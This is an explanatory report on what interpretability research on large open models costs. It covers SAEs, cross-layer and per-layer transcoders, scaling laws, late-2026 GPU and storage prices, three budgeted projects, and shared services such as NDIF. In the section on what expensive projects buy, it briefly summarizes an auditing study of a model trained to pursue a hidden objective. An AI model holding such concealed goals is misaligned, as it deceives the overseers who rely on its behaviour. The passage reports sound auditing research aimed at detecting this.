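This result may not extend to very deep models. Much of the evidence in *Circuit Tracing* comes from a small model with 18 layers, where a CLT latent takes five times as much compute to train as a per-layer one. On Llama 3.1 405B, the saving CLTs need to break even is six times as large. Deeper models may well have more duplicates to remove, but nobody knows whether the number grows that fast. Sparse kernels would help CLTs more than per-layer transcoders, because these kernels save the most compute in the decoder.

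McDougall and colleagues also compared the two on Gemma 3 1B. For an example prompt, the CLT's attribution graph needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output. This supports the claim that CLTs give simpler circuits, but the comparison did not control for training cost.

A group can train per-layer transcoders one at a time on a single GPU, while the CLT needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs throughout training. FLOP counts don't reflect this difference. For Kimi K2 Thinking, training per-layer transcoders with ten million latents in total on 5 billion tokens would take about 2,400 H100-hours. Each layer's transcoder has 38 GB of training state and takes 40 hours on one H100. A group could start with the ten layers that matter most for its question. It could also train transcoders for Llama 3.1 405B one layer at a time, at about 44 H100-hours per layer and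 5,500 in total.

Designs in between may need fewer parameters. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of a CLT's benefit could come from one linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all latents, instead of separate decoder vectors for each latent. They present this only as a possible optimization. On Kimi K2 Thinking, it would reduce a CLT with 10 million latents from 2.3 trillion parameters to about 240 billion.

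For models above 100 billion parameters, per-layer transcoders are the better first choice. Ameisen and colleagues say other groups may find them easier to implement or more cost-effective.

### How many latents and tokens a large model needs

The cost formulas take the number of latents and the number of tokens as given. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to series of training runs, give some guidance on choosing both numbers.

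Templeton and colleagues looked for the lowest training loss at each compute budget. The loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They warn that this could change at larger budgets. Ameisen and colleagues followed a similar rule for CLTs, increasing the number of steps slightly more slowly than the number of latents. They call this rule a rough best guess.

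Gao and colleagues argue that the lowest loss for a given budget may be the wrong goal, because researchers want the latents themselves, and an SAE with more latents reconstructs activations more easily whether or not its latents are better. They therefore also trained SAEs until the loss stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. They add that this pattern cannot hold indefinitely, because each latent would receive fewer and fewer training examples.

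The choice of rule makes a big difference for a large SAE. Suppose that 3 billion tokens are right for 131,072 latents on Kimi K2 Thinking. The table extends this to 16.8 million latents:

| How tokens grow with latents | Tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $m^{0.6}$ | 55 billion | 45,000 |
| $m^{0.65}$ | 70 billion | 57,000 |
| In proportion to $m$ | 384 billion | 311,000 |

All three rules give more than the 40 billion tokens in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope suite also used fewer tokens than the $m^{0.65}$ rule requires. Its SAEs trained on 4 billion tokens at 16,000 latents and 16 billion at a million, while *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calculates that the rule would require about 60 billion at a million. Large SAEs that stop training before convergence are evidently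 still useful enough to release, so a researcher with a limited budget can reasonably stop early too.

Training also requires a minimum number of different activations. At the ratio of different activations to latents in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 16.8 million latents would need 20 to 41 billion different activations, about as many as Gao and colleagues used for the whole training run. At that size, replaying activations would help little.

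More latents bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error on GPT-4 to

$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k},$$

where $k$ is the number of active latents per token, and an error of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation. The second term does not depend on $m$, so it is the error that remains however large the SAE becomes. With 32 active latents, going from 131,072 to 16.8 million latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, of which 0.20 is this fixed part. On Kimi K2 Thinking, the larger SAE in the earlier example costs 1,700 times as much as the smaller one.

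Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 at 131,072 latents lowers the error to 0.34 and takes almost no extra compute, but researchers then have four times as many latents to explain for each activation. Finding rare or specific concepts still requires a large dictionary, and the error is a poor measure of whether a dictionary contains them.

CLTs follow a similar pattern. Zhuo and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents fixed, the unexplained variance fell as $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the total number of latents per layer. Doubling $m$ therefore lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%, and halving the variance would take about 76 times as many latents. They tested only 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer because the cost of training kept them from testing more.

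None of these laws predicts how many latents a particular large model needs. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as the SAE grew. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* similarly reports that, with 32,000 latents, the best SAE explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B but only 74.3% in Qwen3-8B.

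The laws fitted on the largest models are the hardest to apply to other models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, and Templeton and colleagues withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and the units on some of their plots. Both sets of results show that the trends continue in frontier models, but outside researchers can't use them to relate the number of latents to the number of parameters. Koriagin and colleagues used public models, but the largest has only 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For MoE models, it is also unclear whether the number of concepts depends on total or active parameters, which differ by a factor of 30 in Kimi K2 Thinking.

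A short series of SAEs trained on the model being studied is a better guide to how many latents to use than a scaling law fitted to another model. Training SAEs with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents on a billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 17 H100-hours in total, and each SAE fits on one H100. If the error or the quality of the latents barely improves at the largest size, there is little reason to train an SAE with millions of latents.

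The same runs can set the learning rate, which otherwise needs expensive trials at full size. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate that converges falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of latents, so an SAE with 64 times as many latents needs about an eighth of the rate. The budget should also include any extra runs to tune JumpReLU's sparsity penalty. TopK doesn't need these runs. It also left 3% of latents dead in the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, while JumpReLU left 41% dead.

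## Pricing three projects

At late-2026 prices, the GPU-hours and terabytes estimated earlier cost a few thousand dollars for either a probe and steering study on Llama 3.1 405B or an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. A CLT on Kimi K2 Thinking costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars and probably more than a million.

### GPU prices in late 2026

Cloud companies rent out GPUs in three ways. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Customers with a reservation pay for a fixed period whether or not they use the GPUs. Spot GPUs are cheaper, but the provider can take them back at short notice.

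The prices below are per GPU-hour on eight-GPU servers, before tax. They come from three companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, CoreWeave, Nebius (*AI Cloud pricing*) and Lambda (*AI cloud pricing*), and from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, whose *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* covers reservations.

| | Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, on-demand | 4 December | $8.07 | $8.14 | $14.38 |
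| CoreWeave, spot | 4 December | $2.78 | $2.96 | $5.01 |
| Nebius, on-demand | 25 November | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 |
| Lambda, on-demand | 15 October | $3.99 | not listed | $6.69 |
| AWS, reserved | 2 August | $4.72–5.19 | $5.97–6.87 | $12.36 |

The AWS row is out of date because AWS raised these prices by about 15% in October (Kurschat, *Amazon-Aktie*, 2026). *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025, updated October 2026) gives the new H100 price as $5.97. The same increase would put the H200 at $6.87 to $7.89 and the B200 at about $14.20.

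A low list price helps only if the provider has GPUs available. On-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In November, InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that customers had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand servers from AWS.

Market prices also differ from list prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. By 28 November, the market price was $2.95 an hour for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 cost 2.3 times as much as the H100, although CoreWeave lists them at nearly the same price.

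Llama 3.1 405B in bf16 fits on one H200 server or two H100 servers, and which option is cheaper depends on the provider. At November's market prices, the two H100 servers cost $47 an hour together and the H200 server costs $55. At Nebius's list prices, the two H100 servers cost $72 and the H200 server costs $43. It's therefore worth asking for both quotes, though splitting the model across two servers makes the software more complicated.

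The low estimates for the projects below use Nebius's prices and the high estimates use CoreWeave's on-demand prices, because both companies list prices for all three GPUs and for storage.

### How much prices rose during the year

Prices have risen roughly 30% to 70% from those listed earlier in CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing*, Nebius's documentation and Lambda's *8x NVIDIA B200 instances are now available on-demand! Launch today*.

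| Price per GPU-hour | Earlier | Late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, H100 | $6.16 (December 2025) | $8.07 | 31% |
| CoreWeave, H200 | $6.31 (December 2025) | $8.14 | 29% |
| CoreWeave, B200 | $8.60 (December 2025) | $14.38 | 67% |
| Lambda, H100 | $2.99 (January 2026) | $3.99 | 33% |
| Lambda, B200 | $4.99 (January 2026) | $6.69 | 34% |
| Nebius, B200 | $5.50 (May 2026) | $8.50 | 55% |

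Nebius's October price increase was its second in three months, Gopal and Jayaprakash reported in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. It raised the price of an H200 from $4.50 to $5.40 and of a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

AWS raised its reservation prices three times. In January, the price of one type of eight-H200 server rose from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Prices rose by about another 20% in July, as Converge Digest reported in *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026), and by another 15% in October. The server now costs about $55 an hour, 59% more than before the January increase.

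Budgets from 2025 are therefore a poor guide. Prices were still falling then, and AWS announced cuts of up to 45% for on-demand H100 servers (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025).

Market prices for the newer GPUs rose faster than list prices. Between January and October 2026, market prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the data company Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

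There were some signs in late November that rental prices were starting to fall. SpaceX, which rents out its own data centres, cut its price for smaller Blackwell clusters (the B200's generation) from around $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. It also offered H200s for early 2027 at about $5, below the market price. Sen reported these prices second-hand from SemiAnalysis in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Price cuts by a single supplier trying to replace a large tenant are weak evidence of a general fall, so a project planned for 2027 needs fresh quotes.

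### Storage prices

Object storage keeps files on the provider's servers independently of any GPU. CoreWeave charges $60 per TB per month for its fastest tier and $15 for its cold tier. Nebius charges about $14 per TB per month for standard storage, plus another $14 for each TB transferred out. CoreWeave doesn't charge for transfers.

Rented servers also come with local disks at no separate charge, but users have to move the data elsewhere before the rental ends. An eight-GPU H100, H200 or B200 server from CoreWeave has 61 TB, and the equivalent Lambda server has 22 TiB (24 TB).

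### Project one: probes and steering on Llama 3.1 405B

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples. The project runs 5,000 prompts through the model, saves the last token's vector at all 126 layers, trains probes on the vectors and then tests steering. It uses one eight-H200 server for 40 hours, or 320 GPU-hours:

$$320 \times \$5.40 = \$1{,}728 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 320 \times \$8.14 = \$2{,}605 .$$

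The saved vectors take up 21 GB, which costs at most $1.26 a month to store. The vectors for any one layer take up only 164 MB, so researchers can train the probes on a laptop after the rental ends.

The model runs for only a small part of the 40 hours. If the prompts average 500 tokens, processing them all takes about 11 minutes at the earlier estimate of 3,900 tokens per second. Generating 200 tokens for each prompt at five steering strengths adds 5 million tokens, which might take an hour or two in large batches. The rest of the time is for loading the model, fixing hooks, looking at results and trying again. A researcher who tests all the code on Llama 3.1 8B first could probably finish in far fewer hours.

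### Project two: a one-layer SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking

The estimate is the sum of Goodfire's 480 GPU-hours for 3 billion tokens, assumed to be on H200s, and 19 H100-hours to train one SAE with 131,072 latents.

| | Nebius | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations, 480 H200-hours | $2,592 | $3,907 |
| Training one SAE, 19 H100-hours | $86 | $153 |
| Storing 33 TB for a month | $452 | $1,980 |
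| **Total** | **$3,130** | **$6,040** |

If Goodfire's speed required B200s, the totals would be about $4,600 and $9,000.

Most of the possible savings are in collection and storage. Collection suits spot GPUs because it can resume after an interruption without losing files already written. At CoreWeave's spot price, it would cost about $1,400 instead of $3,907. Replaying a cache of 320 million activations would save more, bringing the whole project below $400 at Nebius's prices.

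### Project three: a CLT on Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a CLT with 10 million latents on 5 billion tokens takes at least 38,000 H100-hours. That costs $171,000 at Nebius's price and $307,000 at CoreWeave's. At November's market price, it would cost $112,000.

Storing the training data would cost almost as much as the training, or more. The inputs and outputs of every MLP take up 8.7 PB uncompressed, and storing them for a month costs about $120,000 at Nebius and $525,000 in CoreWeave's fastest tier. Regenerating them by running Kimi K2 Thinking again takes about 800 GPU-hours and costs $4,300 to $6,500 on H200s. Storing the data for a month is therefore cheaper than regenerating it for each use only if it is used more than about 28 times that month at Nebius or 81 times at CoreWeave. Even if saving every layer halved the model's speed, regenerating the data would be much cheaper for the few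 full-size runs a project is likely to need.

The language model can run alongside the training, which avoids the need for a stored cache. The roughly 450 H100s that hold the CLT's training state would finish training in three and a half days. They would use about 16,000 tokens per second, slightly more than one Kimi server produced in Goodfire's run, so two servers could supply them. The project then costs $175,000 to $313,000.

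B200s might be cheaper for this job at Nebius's prices. A B200 costs 1.9 times as much as an H100 there but has about 2.3 times the 16-bit peak speed. If both ran at half their peak speed, the training would cost about $142,000 on B200s instead of $171,000 on H100s. B200s also have more memory, so around 200 would be enough. At November's market prices, though, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much as an H100, so the training would cost more on B200s.

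### Costs that the simple totals leave out

**Slow code.** The two published CLT runs took about five and seven times as long as the formula predicts. A fivefold slowdown would raise the training cost to between $855,000 and $1.5 million. SAE training has reached the assumed speed, so project two's estimate doesn't need this adjustment.

**Sweeps and failed experiments.** *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that development had about half as much environmental impact as the final training runs. A multiplier of 1.5 is therefore reasonable, although the evidence comes from language models, not dictionaries. It is fairly generous for project two, where training twelve SAEs instead of one adds about 30% to the total. Sweeps for the CLT have to be small, because a single repeat at full size doubles the training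 cost, while ten trial runs with a tenth of the latents and a tenth of the tokens add 10%.

**Hardware failures.** Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job of 38,000 GPU-hours would average a little under one interruption, and a job five times as long would average about four. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, which suggests a multiplier of about 1.1 for software that saves its progress regularly, though failures hardly matter for projects one and two.

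A researcher who does the 40 hours of project one in a working week, but keeps the server from Monday morning to Friday evening, pays for 104 hours, which multiplies the cost by 2.6. Reloading the model takes about 14 minutes at 1 GB per second, so returning the server each night is much cheaper, provided another one is available the next morning. SemiAnalysis observed that customers with on-demand GPUs were unwilling to give them back despite higher prices.

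Minimum rental periods can have the same effect. AWS sells reservations of at least one day, so ten servers reserved for Goodfire's six-hour job would sit idle for three-quarters of the time. Three servers would do the same work in 20 hours and sit idle for only four. Lambda rents large clusters for at least two weeks. At its 256-GPU cluster price of $5.54 per GPU-hour, renting 450 H100s for two weeks would cost about $840,000, even if the CLT run finished in three and a half days.

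Downloading the 33 TB from project two costs about $460 at Nebius, as much as storing it there for a month, and nothing at CoreWeave. Moving 8.7 PB out of Nebius's storage once would cost about $122,000, which is another reason not to store it.

**Labelling latents.** After training, researchers usually ask a language model to describe what each latent responds to, based on text that activates it. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Juang, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, 2024) estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the same rates, labelling project two's 131,072 latents would cost $110 to $740, and the CLT's 10 million would cost $8,700 to $57,000. Model prices have changed since 2024, and checking the labels takes more model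 calls. A researcher can save most of this money by labelling only the latents that turn up in an experiment.

**Engineering time.** Goodfire hasn't published how long its staff spent modifying the inference server, so there is no good basis for a multiplier. But salaries can easily exceed the cloud bill for the smaller projects. If an engineer costs $100 an hour with overheads, 31 hours of work would cost as much as the lower estimate for project two.

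The adjusted totals below use the 104-hour rental for project one. Projects two and three include the multiplier of 1.5 and labels for all the latents. Project two also includes one download, and project three includes the factors of 5 and 1.1. None of the totals includes salaries or idle time on reserved clusters.

| | Simple total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering on Llama 3.1 405B | $1,700–2,600 | $4,500–6,800 |
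| One-layer SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking | $3,100–6,000 | $5,300–9,800 |
| CLT on Kimi K2 Thinking | $175,000–313,000 | $1.4–2.6 million |

### What the more expensive projects buy

When a researcher can already describe what they want to detect, a dictionary usually adds little to a probe. In the best-known test, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts not in the training data. A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a small number of SAE latents did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts.

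The SAEs hadn't been trained on chat data, and adding it closed about half the gap. But a probe on the SAE's reconstructions did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. After these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAE latents with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets. They tested conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few examples, noisy labels and test data that differs from the training data. SAE latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods didn't consistently improve results.

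*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers both concept detection and steering. The difference between two groups' average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept, and SAEs were not competitive. For steering, prompting the model worked better than any method that changed its activations. Project one should therefore include a prompting baseline, which costs almost nothing.

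Some results are more favorable to SAEs. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) found that classifiers built on SAE latents could match probes at detecting prompts about biological weapons. The public comparisons also use models of around 9 billion parameters or less, so they don't establish how SAEs and probes would compare on a trillion-parameter model. Still, project two costs several thousand dollars and a probe on the same model costs much less, so the SAE would need a clear advantage to be worth buying for detection alone.

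Supporters of dictionaries mainly reply that detection is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts that someone has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They point out that the negative results concern concepts chosen in advance, while the more encouraging results come from open-ended searches, such as looking for unexpected differences between two sets of texts.

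The experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) comes closer to the situation of a researcher who doesn't know what to probe for. Four teams tried to find a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. SAEs were among the successful teams' tools, but these teams also searched the training data and questioned the model directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

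Goodfire used its SAE in this exploratory way, searching the latents of Kimi K2 Thinking for interesting concepts and then steering the model's chain of thought with them in real time. It doesn't report a comparison with steering vectors from labelled prompts, which would show whether the steering needed the SAE. Such vectors couldn't have replaced the search, because someone has to have a concept in mind to choose the prompts.

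The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is for tracing how latents affect one another, which comparisons of detection accuracy don't measure. Per-layer transcoders with the same total of 10 million latents also allow this tracing, and they cost only $11,000 to $19,000 to train. A CLT gives simpler graphs but costs at least 16 times as much, which is hard to justify on current evidence before trying the per-layer version.

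## What academic groups can afford and borrow

The probe study and the one-layer SAE cost a few thousand dollars each and could fit within an ordinary research grant, but the CLT could not. A university group also needs a machine that can hold the model, and much university hardware is too small. The group can rent a server, apply for time on a larger academic machine, or send its experiments to a model that another institution already runs.

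### One study's itemized budget

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) list the compute used for their whole paper, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They asked whether transcoder latents offer anything that a model's own MLP neurons don't, and did most of the work on Gemma 3 4B.

| Work | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Training runs and sweeps at one layer | 300 |
| Five transcoders trained on all layers | 140 |
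| Sweeps with JumpReLU transcoders | 225–350 |
| Saving activations for probes | 75 |
| Attribution graphs | 65 |
| Saving activations for interpretability scores | 40 |
| Probes for two-word phrases | 30 |
| Other analyses and case studies | about 20 |

These entries add up to roughly 900 to 1,020 hours, and the paper gives a rounded total of 1,000 to 1,200. At late-2026 rental prices, the paper's total would cost $5,400 to $9,800, about as much as the adjusted estimate for an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. The total excludes exploratory runs, several thousand CPU-hours for fitting probes, and 70,000 to 100,000 calls to Claude models that judged the results.

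The hours are on an academic scale, but they didn't come from a university allocation. Piotrowski works at Anthropic, and Shabalin is at Georgia Tech and in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used a private cluster and had support from the fellowship, a small grant from the AI safety organization BlueDot, and compute from the company White Circle.

About three-quarters of the time went into training transcoders, mainly because the study trained so many. A typical run took three hours, so the 300 hours at one layer would be enough for about 100 runs. The 6-FLOP rule gives a similar time per run. Training a transcoder with 262,144 latents on the run's 490 million tokens takes 2.2 hours, and running Gemma up to that layer adds about an hour and a half.

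Using 1,100 hours as a yardstick, the projects on large models compare as follows:

| Project | GPU-hours | Multiple of the study's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve SAEs on one layer of Kimi, from a cache of 320 million activations | 170 | 0.15 |
| Probes and steering on Llama 3.1 405B | 320 | 0.3 |
| One SAE on Kimi, from 3 billion activations | 500 | 0.45 |
| Per-layer transcoders for all of Kimi | 3,200 | 3 |
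| CLT on Kimi | 38,000–190,000 | 35–170 |

Even a large sweep is possible on Kimi K2 Thinking if it is limited to one layer. Collecting activations for 490 million tokens once would take about 80 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed, and training 100 transcoders with 262,144 latents each would take about 620 GPU-hours. The MLP's inputs and outputs would fill 14 TB. The same sweep on Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1,700 GPU-hours and 32 TB.

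The study's results also bear on whether to train transcoders at all. In the later layers of most models tested, around half or more of latent activations came from latents that closely matched a single MLP neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons and trained a small linear correction to their output. This changed the model's predictions less than substituting a transcoder did. But the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately and represented specific phrases much better.

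Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below 4, and they say this minimum practically rules out transcoders for MoE models. The factor appears to be the number of latents per neuron. One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking has about 790,000 neurons across its experts, so its transcoder would need about 3.2 million latents, compared with 164,000 in the per-layer estimate above. Their main results cover only dense models of up to 27 billion parameters, and their work on MoE models is preliminary. Still, neurons need no dictionary training, so they are a good first option for a group with a small budget.

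### What university machines can hold

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes two German university servers, one at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences and one at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran their tests on a node with four H100s. The table shows which of the two example models each machine could hold.

| Machine | GPU memory | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
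|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s | about 320 GB | 4-bit only | does not fit |
| Ansbach, eight RTX A6000s | 384 GB | 4-bit only | does not fit |
| FAU, eight AMD MI300Xs | 1,536 GB | bf16, 726 GB left | 4-bit, 942 GB left |

The two smaller machines could run Llama 3.1 405B only at a precision that may change individual latents. All three could train the SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, because the SAE's 30 GB of training state fits on one GPU. Training would take about five days on a single A6000 running at half its peak speed. A group with modest hardware therefore needs a large machine only to collect the activations.

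Academic groups can apply for time on large machines through the NAIRR pilot and ACCESS in the United States, and through EuroHPC in Europe. The limit on GPUs per job matters as well as the total GPU-hours. The CLT would need about 450 H100s at once, so it couldn't run on a system that limits each job to 64 GPUs, even with a large allocation. The one-layer SAE needs only a single node with enough memory for about 60 hours, and the run can stop and resume.

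Academic clusters also have rules that make large models awkward to run. At FAU, Heithoff and colleagues couldn't use Docker, the standard tool for packaging server software, because it requires administrator rights. They rewrote much of the setup for Apptainer, an alternative for shared clusters. Moving from Nvidia to AMD GPUs was easier because PyTorch hides most of the differences.

The time limit on each job was harder to work around. A cluster's scheduler gives a job its GPUs for a fixed period, so a model can't stay loaded between jobs. Every new job has to load the weights again, which takes about 14 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B at 1 GB per second. The delay hardly matters for a ten-hour collection job, but it is a serious nuisance for a researcher who wants to try one idea, look at the result and try another.

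Fellowships and small grants often give money instead of GPU time. At the two providers' list prices, $1,000 buys 123 to 185 H200-hours, or 15 to 23 hours on an eight-GPU server.

### Which models researchers have studied

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lagged behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and kept the 184 papers that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

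Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% did not study any model that scored 40% or more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure were also holding researchers back, since more capable open models were available for much of that time.

The survey also found that the median open-weight model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. This ratio is more useful today than the MMLU figure, because recent models with only a few billion parameters score well above 40%. A new count using the same threshold would look much better even if researchers were still using models of the same size.

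These figures are now dated. The papers also all came from one survey's reference list, which may favour well-known work on small models. Some older models had no published MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used scores from models of similar size.

Later evidence suggests that researchers don't move to larger models just because they have the hardware. Heithoff and colleagues offered their users a 70-billion-parameter model in 2025, but they mostly chose GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. Shabalin and Piotrowski had H200s in 2026 and still did most of their work on a 4-billion-parameter model. Small models let researchers repeat experiments more times, and they are often the ones with published dictionaries to compare against.

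### How many researchers can share one model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded and lets researchers run experiments on them over the internet. Northeastern University developed it with the Delta supercomputing project at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, which turns the code into an intervention graph. The graph lists the operations in an experiment and the points where they connect to the model. Some connections read an activation, and others write a changed value back. An experiment then runs in these steps:

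1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside an NNsight block. NNsight records the operations without running them. It can also check the code on placeholder tensors that have shapes but no values, which catches many mistakes before any GPU does any work.
2. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The model's weights never leave the server.
3. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model. When its turn comes, every GPU that holds part of the model receives the whole graph.
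4. The model runs. At each connection, the GPUs assemble the complete activation from their separate parts, apply the researcher's operations, split the result again and continue.
5. The server keeps only the values that the researcher marked for saving, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

The fourth step should prevent most errors caused by reading partial vectors on a split model. Within one pass, the graph can't express a change to an early layer that depends on an activation the model computes later.

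Researchers can safely share one copy of a model on NDIF because they send it a graph instead of a program. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF's users can only add operations to a run, and these disappear when the run ends. They can read a copy of the parameters but can't alter the ones other users depend on.

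A graph can compute gradients as well as run a forward pass, and a session can send a series of passes as one request, including a training loop. The parameters and the optimizer are then on the server, and only the finished result comes back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains a linear map between the first two layers of Llama 3.1 405B. The code sets the vectors' length to 4,096, so anyone who copies it needs to change this to the model's width of 16,384.

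### What sharing does to speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF against their own four-H100 node. The test was activation patching on one batch of 32 short prompts.

| | Private node | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, setup | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one batch | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, setup | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one batch | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

NDIF takes less time to set up than a private node because the model is already loaded, but each batch takes longer because the request and results have to cross the network. The paper claims faster running times for models of 3 billion parameters or more, but in its tables NDIF takes longer per batch at every size, so the advantage must come from loading. The private node becomes faster overall after about 114 batches for Llama 3.1 70B and after eight or nine for the 8-billion-parameter model.

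A group that already has a suitable machine therefore gains little speed from NDIF on a long experiment. The service benefits groups that don't have one. These timings only cover models up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't establish how fast Llama 3.1 405B runs on the service.

Queueing for the server could delay experiments more than the network does. In a load test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B. Each sent prompts of up to 24 repeated words and saved the output of one random layer. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server ran requests one at a time. Waits also became less predictable. The developers planned to combine several users' requests into a single forward pass, which should help with short experiments like these.

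Petals, an older system, has volunteers each host some of a model's layers and sends the activations between their computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that Petals and NDIF performed about equally well on the same GPU for ordinary text prediction. For activation patching, NDIF was much faster because it changes the activation on the server, while Petals has to send it to the researcher's computer to be changed and then receive it back.

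This difference would grow with the size of the model. The residual stream for a 4,096-token text is 134 MB at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B. The network in the Petals test carried about 60 MB per second, so sending the residual stream to the researcher and back would add about 4.5 seconds to each intervention. Intervening at all 126 layers would add more than nine minutes. With NDIF, the researcher could compute the change in the answer's logit on the server and download only one number per layer.

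### Which large models researchers can borrow

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell. NDIF also hosts smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but the name also covers much smaller versions, so readers can check the service's status page for the exact model. Researchers can register for a free key.

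The list is no longer fixed. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited users to test hot-swapping, which replaces one loaded model with another as demand changes. It also planned to let users deploy any model from Hugging Face. The site now offers deployment on demand, including for intermediate training checkpoints. The setup times in the table above don't apply to models that still have to be loaded. The site's examples don't include Kimi K2 Thinking.

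NDIF has no access to closed models such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the companies that own these models could run the same kind of service without releasing the weights, and encourage them to do so.

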